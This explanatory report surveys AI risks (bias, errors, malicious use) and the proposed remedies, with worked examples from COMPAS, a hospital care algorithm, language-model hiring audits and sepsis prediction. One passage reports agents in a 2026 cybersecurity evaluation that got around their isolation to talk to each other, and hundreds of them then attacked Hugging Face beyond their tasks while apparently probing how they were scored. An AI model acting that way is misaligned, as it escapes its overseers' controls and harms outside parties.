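# Bias, errors and malicious use of AI: how well transparency, ethics and human augmentation work against them

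## What are the three risks and the three remedies?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that learn patterns from data and use them to make predictions, produce text or pictures, or take actions. Banks use AI to help decide who gets a loan, doctors use it to read scans, and office workers use it to draft letters. Short introductions to its dangers tend to name the same few, mainly bias, errors and malicious use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a lesson for software engineers, warns of incorrect predictions, misuse and discrimination. The Policing Project's *Understanding AI Risk*, an explainer on public safety technology, covers inaccuracy, privacy, equity and misuse. The Australian Government's *Know the risks* lists accuracy and bias among the common risks. Three remedies are often proposed for these risks. They are transparency, ethics, and using AI to assist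 people instead of replacing them, which advocates call augmentation.

### The three risks

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, where the purpose of the decision cannot justify the difference. Microsoft uses the example of a model that helps a bank approve loans. The model is biased if it turns down women more often than men who are equally likely to repay. A single odd refusal is not bias, because it is not systematic. Treating people with heavy debts differently from people with none is not bias either, because a lender has good reason to do so. A system can be biased without making decisions about people, as when face-recognition software fails more often on dark skin. Researchers measure the difference in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

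An error is an output that is wrong for the task, produced without any intent to harm. For example, a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and it gives an adult dose. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists made-up facts, faulty computer code and inaccurate medical information among such failures. It traces some of them to people using a system for a job it does not suit. Errors are therefore judged against the task rather than the specification, because software can run as its makers designed it and still give the wrong answer for the job someone uses it for.

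Malicious use means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by cloning a daughter's voice and calling her father to beg for money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible, notes that in cases of misuse the system may work exactly as designed, and the risk comes from human intent.

The three risks differ in how the harm comes about, though its size and its victim may be the same. A bank might refuse a woman a loan because its model learned from decades of lending that favoured men (bias), because the model misread her payslip (error), or because a fraudster used AI-made documents to borrow in her name and wrecked her credit record (malicious use). The first calls for a change to the model, the second for a correction to one file, and the third for a police investigation. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a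 study of AI incidents from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) similarly defends sorting harms by cause on the ground that different people cause them, so prevention has to reach different people.

The three risks can overlap. Intent to harm distinguishes malicious use from error, but bias is a pattern of unequal treatment, which may arise with or without intent. This mismatch causes most of the difficulty in classifying borderline cases.

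### The three remedies and what each one assumes

Transparency means making information about a system available, through explanations or disclosures. An explanation is an account, given to a user or an affected person, of why the system produced a particular output. A disclosure is published information about the whole system, such as a notice, an entry in a public register, an audit summary or a developer's report. Microsoft recommends some of each. It says engineers should tell users a system's purpose and limits, and which features of the data most influence its predictions.

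Neither form prevents harm by itself. Suppose the bank tells the woman that it refused her because of her short employment history. The letter helps her only if several things hold in turn:

- The stated reason is true, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output. Researchers call such an explanation faithful.
- She reads it.
- She understands it well enough to notice that the bank has the wrong start date for her job.
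- She can act on it, because somebody at the bank has the power and the duty to reconsider.

If one of these steps fails, she still has no loan, only a letter. If, for illustration, each of the four steps worked 80% of the time when the earlier ones had worked, all four would work about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A remedy can therefore look sound at each step and still fail more often than it succeeds.

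Disclosure depends on other people to work. An organisation has to publish accurate information, and a journalist, regulator, customer or competitor has to find it, understand it and be able to make the organisation lose money, customers or reputation. The organisation then has to respond by changing the system, even though it could more cheaply reword the notice or stop publishing.

Ethics is the vaguest of the three remedies. In practice it means written principles and ethics review, in which a person or body checks a project against those principles and may advise on it, change it or stop it. For this to work, the principles must be precise enough to rule something out. "Be fair" forbids nothing until someone says what would count as unfair in a loan model. Reviewers must also see the project while engineers can still change it, and they must spot the problem. The result then depends on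 how much power they have. Reviewers who can only advise need managers who are willing to listen, and even a veto works only if the company respects it when doing so costs money.

Human augmentation means using AI to assist the people who make a decision instead of replacing them. For example, a radiologist might read a scan with software that marks suspicious spots. This arrangement prevents harm if the radiologist can tell a good mark from a bad one, has the time to look and the authority to disagree, and does disagree when the software is wrong. The last condition is the doubtful one, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages this bias.

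People often confuse augmentation with human oversight, which is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent harm. The radiologist above does the job with help from a machine, whereas a content moderator oversees an automatic filter by watching it and stepping in now and then. "Human in the loop" has a narrower meaning than oversight, because it requires a person to act before each output takes effect.

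All of these chains depend on someone, usually the organisation running the system, who wants to avoid harm. That is reasonable to assume of a hospital, but not of a fraudster who clones voices. The fraudster will not disclose the scheme or submit it for review, so the remedies can only work against malicious use through others, such as the company that built the voice model.

### Where the list comes from

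The list seems to have no single author, and augmentation is by far the oldest part. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), written at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. This definition concerns what people can do with a machine's help. It does not claim that people will catch the machine's mistakes, as later accounts of AI risk expected them to do.

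All three remedies had appeared together by January 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), a press release from its annual meeting in Davos, reported a panel's agreement that technology must augment human capability, not replace it, and that designers must consider ethical and legal concerns from the start. Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, added that transparency was imperative. Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised one of the risks. He described face-recognition technology that failed to recognise dark faces, and blamed a lack of diversity among its engineers.

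Rometty presented a set of company principles at the same meeting. IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* states that the purpose of the company's AI is to augment human intelligence and that the systems are to stay within human control. The company promises to make clear when and why it applies AI, where the main data come from and how it trains its systems, because it wanted people to "have confidence" in the systems' recommendations. Confidence is a separate goal from safety, and a disclosure that raises trust in a faulty system leaves its users worse off. The panel's agreement came partly from executives whose companies sold AI, and nobody at the session offered a test of any of the three remedies.

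Over the next few years such principles multiplied. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, counted 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and documents often used the same word to mean different things. Jessica Fjeld and four co-authors made a similar count of 36 documents, chosen partly because senior staff had written them on behalf of an institution. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises their results: fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, transparency and explainability in 94%, professional responsibility in 78% and human control of technology in 69%. The two counts disagree on whether any theme is universal, as might be expected, since the researchers chose different documents and drew up their own headings.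 Both counts measure how often organisations endorse a remedy, but not whether it helped anyone.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) says that by early 2019 analysts had already described well how AI could cause harm through intentional misuse or accidental failure. These correspond to malicious use and errors, two of the three risks now usually listed. The OECD's *The main policy issues that surround AI* makes a similar division, saying that AI may violate human rights either by accident, "for example through undetected bias", or on purpose. It therefore counts bias as a kind of accident rather than a separate category.

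Bias may be listed separately because of a split among researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers were mostly about anticipating dangers from new AI capabilities. The two groups seldom engaged with each other, and by an automated rating, more than 95% of the papers did not address the tensions between the fields. Transparency was one of the few concerns they shared. A list that puts bias beside failures and misuse therefore combines two literatures that developed mostly apart, though the study doesn't prove how any particular list came about.

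### Two larger classifications

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and elsewhere, tried to combine every such list into one. They searched academic databases in April 2024 for documents that classify AI risks, and followed citations and experts' suggestions to find more. Their searches returned 17,288 distinct records. They used machine-learning software to help decide when further screening was no longer worthwhile, and kept 43 of the 91 documents they read in full. Experts' recommendations up to December 2025 brought the total to 74. The team copied 1,725 risks and risk categories from these documents and sorted them in two ways.

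One classification concerns causes. For each risk it records whether a human or an AI system brings it about, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The other concerns effects, and has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI
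6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Of the risks described in the documents, 35% were presented as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with intent left unclear for the rest. AI systems were presented as the cause of 42%, and human decisions as the cause of 38%. These percentages are shares of the risks people have written about, and the repository does not estimate how likely or severe any risk is. The team did not extract and code every entry twice, or test whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

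The three-part list covers about seven of the 24 subdomains, close to the average of eight for the 74 documents. Bias covers unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. Errors cover false information and lack of capability or robustness. Malicious use covers the three subdomains of the fourth domain: influence and surveillance at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. The repository also includes failures of the remedies. Lack of transparency has its own subdomain, and so does over-reliance on AI, which is a risk of asking people to work alongside it.

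Bengio and colleagues wrote the other large classification with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and published it in February 2026. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use consists of criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and the two covered are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

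Bias is missing, which is a recent change. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the previous year's edition, notes that that edition listed bias among the malfunctions, alongside reliability and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues explain in a note that they narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They chose subjects where scientific understanding is weakest and aimed to complement other bodies that study fairness. Their choice is not evidence that bias has gone away. A study of general-purpose AI would leave out many of the systems that sort loan or job applicants anyway, because they are single-purpose tools.

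Hoffmann started instead with harm that had already happened, and derived six ways in which AI causes harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. Hoffmann then checked these against another 200 cases chosen at random. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system does damage simply because of the setting in which an organisation has placed it. The table shows approximate matches between the schemes.

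| Three-part list | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discrimination; unequal performance | Out of scope in 2026 | AI failures |
| Errors | False information; lack of capability or robustness | Malfunctions: reliability | AI failures; failures of human oversight |
| Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious use | Harm by design; AI misuse; attacks on AI systems |
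| No clear place | Socioeconomic and environmental harm; AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control; systemic risks | Integration harm |

### Cases that fit badly

The first difficulty is that bias and error overlap. Face-recognition software that fails on dark faces is biased, and each failure is also an error. Hoffmann therefore puts errors, malfunctions and bias into one class. But a model can be biased without making errors at the task its makers set. If that task is to predict which applicants a prejudiced loan officer would have approved, the model could predict every decision correctly and so reproduce the officer's prejudice.

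Distinguishing errors from bias is also useful in practice because detecting them takes different evidence. An explanation of one output may expose an error, and the parent with the wrong dose can discover it by checking that answer against the packet. Exposing bias usually takes figures for the whole system, because bias exists only in the comparison between groups. The woman refused a loan therefore cannot discover it from her own letter, however truthful the letter is.

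Harms are also hard to classify by intent. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with deliberate harm at one end, unforeseeable accidents at the other, and negligence and recklessness in between. A firm that releases a hiring tool without checking how it treats older applicants does not intend to hurt them, but "error" seems too kind a word. Outsiders can rarely see how the firm reached its decision, so Hoffmann counts such cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is sensible, but it probably makes the unintentional group look larger and more innocent than it is.

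One incident in Hoffmann's study involved all three risks. Antisemitic groups online labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers", and Google's image search then put those pictures at the top of its results for that phrase. The groups acted maliciously, but the search algorithm matched words to pictures as its designers had intended. The results were wrong for anyone shopping for a pram, and they demeaned Jewish people.

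Other harms can arise without bias, error or malice, even when AI systems work well. A system could translate documents accurately, treat everyone alike and serve only honest customers, and translators could still lose their jobs because of it. A handful of companies could also gain great economic or political power by owning the best systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that such risks, including AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence, do not fit a division into misuse and accident, and they proposed looking at structure as well. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in research published before December 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Augmentation addresses the risk to jobs more directly than it addresses bias, errors or malicious use. At Davos in 2017 its advocates talked about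 replacement, new jobs and retraining, and hardly at all about catching mistakes.

The hardest case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. No human intended the attack, and METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the evaluation was scored. Their written reasoning showed agents joining the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned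 tasks. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had incomplete records of the activity and relied heavily on AI tools to read them, so the details are less certain than the main course of events.

Bias played no part in the incident, and it was not malicious use, because no person or group used the agents to attack anyone. That leaves error, since the outcome was wrong for the task and no one meant harm. But the word fits badly, because an error is usually a wrong answer, and here the agents made a sustained joint effort towards a goal that nobody had set. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a separate category for this, misalignment, in which the system itself generates harmful behaviour despite good human intentions. Slattery and colleagues can also accommodate it, because they classify who caused a harm separately from whether the outcome was intentional, so an AI system can be the cause of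 an intentional harm. The incident was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. In February they had judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for such scenarios, but the events of July make that judgement less reassuring.

The list of three risks suits systems that people run for ordinary purposes, where someone makes a decision and someone else bears the result. It suits autonomous agents and economy-wide change much less well, and a remedy that works against the three risks may not help at all with either.

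### What counts as a remedy that works

A remedy works if it leads to less harm than a stated alternative. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants. It starts sending explanations, some applicants complain successfully, and the number drops to 38. Compared with doing nothing, the explanations prevented two wrongful refusals per 1,000. But if paying a clerk to recheck every refusal would have cut the number to 25, the explanations leave 13 more people per 1,000 wrongly refused than the clerk would have. Whether the explanations work therefore depends on which alternative the bank could really have chosen.

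By this standard, adopting a remedy does not show that it works. The 84 ethics guidelines in the 2019 survey are evidence only that organisations wrote guidelines. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are plans for managing risks from more capable models, in 2025, but this is also only a count of documents. Surveys of trust cannot replace measurements of harm, because people can trust a system that fails them. Incident counts are also a poor guide. The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, as Hoffmann points out, so it over-represents whatever catches attention, and its total can rise because reporting has improved or because more people use AI.

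The best evidence comes from comparisons on systems in use on real cases, where chance or an accident of timing decides who gets the remedy. Laboratory experiments are easier to run and often more exact, but a volunteer judging invented loan applications has less at stake than a loan officer with real applicants waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap for AI models, whose performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky they will be afterwards.

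Such evidence takes time, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The standard does not settle when to act, and a regulator may have good reason to require an untested remedy when the harm is serious and the cost is low. Finding out whether the remedy reduced the harm still requires a measurement from before the rule took effect, or from somewhere it did not apply.

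## How does bias get into an AI system, and what would removing it mean?

Engineers usually build a predictive system by collecting records of past cases and choosing a target, the quantity the system should learn to predict from them. Bias can enter through the target, through gaps in the records, or through the past decisions that produced the records. This can happen even if the system never receives anyone's race or sex.

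### A target that stands in badly for what matters

Organisations often cannot measure what they care about, so engineers choose something they can count. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

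The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' prejudices all contribute to this difference in cost.

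The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs had not prevented the bias, because the bias came from the target the algorithm was trained to predict.

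The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This figure comes from rescoring old records. The new version had not reached hospitals when the researchers published, so the figure does not show that sicker Black patients got more care.

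### Unrepresentative data

A system can have the right target and still serve a group badly because its records of that group are too few or too poor. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its mistakes across all records combined. Suppose that 95 of every 100 photographs in a skin-disease dataset show light skin, and that the model is right 90% of the time on light skin and 60% on dark skin. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, and a developer who checks only that number will miss the gap between the two groups.

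*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, describes this pattern in dermatology, where models that learned mostly from light skin do worse on darker skin. Collecting more photographs would solve only part of the problem, because the dermatologists who label the images are also less accurate on dark skin. Instruments can also introduce errors. According to the review, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Those errors carry over into any model that uses the readings.

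Records can also be less complete for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk model that relied on family history of disease, which is less fully reported for Black patients. Leaving race out biased the model, which then underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4% and made the predictions more accurate for Black patients.

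### Feedback from past decisions

Some records mainly show what officials or managers did. Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods sell drugs. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 30 sellers there, but only 10 in the other. A model that predicts arrests will rate sellers in the first neighbourhood as three times as risky, although both have the same amount of crime. If the police then send more patrols where the model predicts arrests, they will make still more arrests there, and next year's data will seem to confirm the prediction.

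Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite evidence from Seattle that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. They also point out that, of two people with identical arrest records, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate that person as the greater risk.

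This problem is harder to notice in lending. A bank that refuses loans to women never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its records cannot show the mistake. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) says that hiring software has a similar weakness because it learns from employers' own biased choices.

### How researchers measure bias

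Before engineers can remove bias, someone has to decide how to measure equal treatment. The simplest measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below it as adverse impact, and the employer must then justify its method as necessary for the job. New York City's bias audit law requires auditors to calculate the same ratio.

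The impact ratio is easy to calculate because it ignores who was qualified. For the same reason, a low ratio does not prove bias, and a ratio of 1 does not rule it out. The ratio also depends on the employer's cutoff score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. If only applicants with a 5 advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants advanced at higher rates than White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants advanced at higher rates, and with a cutoff of 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but an employer could choose a cutoff that made its audit look good.

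Two other common measures compare predictions with what later happened:

- **Equal false positive rates.** The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those for whom the predicted event never happens. If it is equal across groups, people who would not reoffend face the same chance of a false alarm whichever group they belong to.
- **Equal predictive value.** The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. If it is equal, a flag is equally reliable for every group.

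In most real settings, a system cannot meet both of these conditions and also identify the same share of true cases in each group, even though both sound like minimum requirements for fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with new arrests over the following two years, treating any score above "low" as a flag. The table shows results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The first row is calculated from its counts.

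| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* and pointed to predictive value, which was about the same for both groups. Both sides had their main figures right. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

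The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two findings go together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that holds for any system that flags people:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the system flags.

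The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly flags TPR × pN of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one, so the number of false flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a system that predicts reoffending has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the system flags 400 of them. Since 80% of flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in total, including 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend and the system flags 160 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, or 5%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group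 as in the second, even though the PPV and TPR are the same for both.

Closing the gap in false positive rates makes another measure unequal. Suppose the county accepted a 20% false positive rate in the second group too, while still flagging 80% of reoffenders. The system would then flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly, so half of its flags in that group would be false, compared with a fifth in the first. If the county instead held the false positive rate at 5% and the PPV at 0.8 in both groups, the system would flag only 20% of reoffenders in the first group and 80% in the second.

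Most of the COMPAS gap comes from this arithmetic. ProPublica's figures for all defendants give a PPV of 0.61 and a TPR of 0.63. With base rates of 51% and 39%, these values produce false positive rates of about 41% and 25%, a gap of 16 points compared with the 21 ProPublica found. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for systems that give scores instead of flags. The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

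Better data could shrink the conflict. The base rates here count arrests, and if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in offending is smaller than 12 points. But unless the difference is zero or the predictions are perfect, somebody still has to choose between equal predictive value and equal false positive rates. The argument for equal predictive value is that a judge should be able to read a score the same way for every defendant. The argument for equal false positive rates is that a false flag can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, and that person is not helped by flags being equally reliable on average.

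Choosing a measure of fairness is a value judgement. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Data can show how many people would be wrongly detained under each measure and how many crimes it would fail to prevent, but they cannot settle how many wrongful detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime, or how the burden should fall on different groups.

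### Audits of language models in hiring

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now read job applications, and several teams have tested whether they treat applicants equally. Most use a method from economics called the correspondence experiment, in which researchers prepare applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of race or sex. Any consistent difference in the response must therefore come from that sign.

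Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest comparison of models. Using about 6,000 real American job advertisements, they gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

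None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards repeated this. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. (Two of those nine gaps are no longer clear under a stricter test that allows for the number of models.) GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overshot and then improved, but they did not test this.

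In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the same direction. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias in simple tests, but it stopped working once they added realistic context to the task. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

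Salary estimates showed the opposite bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent. Part of the gender gap came from wording, since the male versions also used words like "technical" and the female ones words like "understanding". When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

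A model could well invite more women to interview and also suggest paying them less, so these findings may all be correct. Other results are harder to reconcile. GPT-3.5 favoured White and male applicants in Gao and colleagues' test, but when Gaebler and colleagues gave it full applications for teaching jobs, it rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by An and others in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two earlier audits of one version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The job, the form of the answer and the wording of the request all seem to affect the result, so an employer cannot rely on an audit of the same model doing a different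 task.

The size of a gap also means little without the overall selection rate. In a well-known experiment with human employers in Boston and Chicago, the callback rate for White-sounding names was 3.2 points higher than the 6.5% rate for Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of about 0.67, well below the four-fifths line. If a model advanced 50% of one group and 47% of another, the gap would be almost as large, but the ratio would be 0.94.

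All these audits tested models in invented hiring processes. Real hiring software often combines parts from several vendors, and Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that a résumé-reading tool that shows no bias on its own may still contribute to bias when an employer adds a ranking algorithm and a cutoff. The audits therefore show that models can respond to an applicant's name, but not how many real applicants have lost a job because of it.

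### What technical corrections achieve and cost

Changing the target has the best evidence behind it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same hospital data with different targets, then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Share of all costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
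| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from cost to chronic conditions made it worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. That loss matters to an insurer that wants to control spending, but not to a hospital that wants to help the sick. Checking for a bad target may take fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compared possible targets for the same problem using records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

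Removing inputs can help when nobody can measure a better target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data and kept cost as the target, but dropped past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size, and more Black patients, so it improved both accuracy and fairness. This worked because the discarded inputs were more closely related to spending than to illness. Removing race had the opposite effect in the family-history case, so engineers need to know how their data were produced before deciding what to drop.

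Simple corrections have worked poorly on language models. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, but the pattern of its ratings persisted. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications also changed little. Karvonen and Marks had more success by identifying the patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralising them while the model ran. This brought the bias below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, while largely preserving performance. The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model usually do not have.

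People can also correct a biased score by hand, and Obermeyer and colleagues checked how well that worked. Doctors at the hospital saw the algorithm's results and helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

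## How do AI systems go wrong without any bias or bad intent?

An AI system can produce wrong outputs even when it treats every group alike and the people using it mean well. A model may encounter cases unlike those in its training data. An organisation may apply a mistaken rule to everyone. A language model may make up facts, or answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. These errors have different causes, and a test that exposes one kind can miss another.

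### Cases unlike the training data

A predictive model learns which patterns went with which outcomes in one set of records. Its predictions hold elsewhere only if the same patterns still go with the same outcomes. When they don't, researchers call the problem dataset shift. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only for patients who look very ill. A model trained there will treat the order as a sign of illness. If another hospital gives the test to everyone on arrival, the model will rate healthy people there as ill, although nobody has changed the software.

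The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

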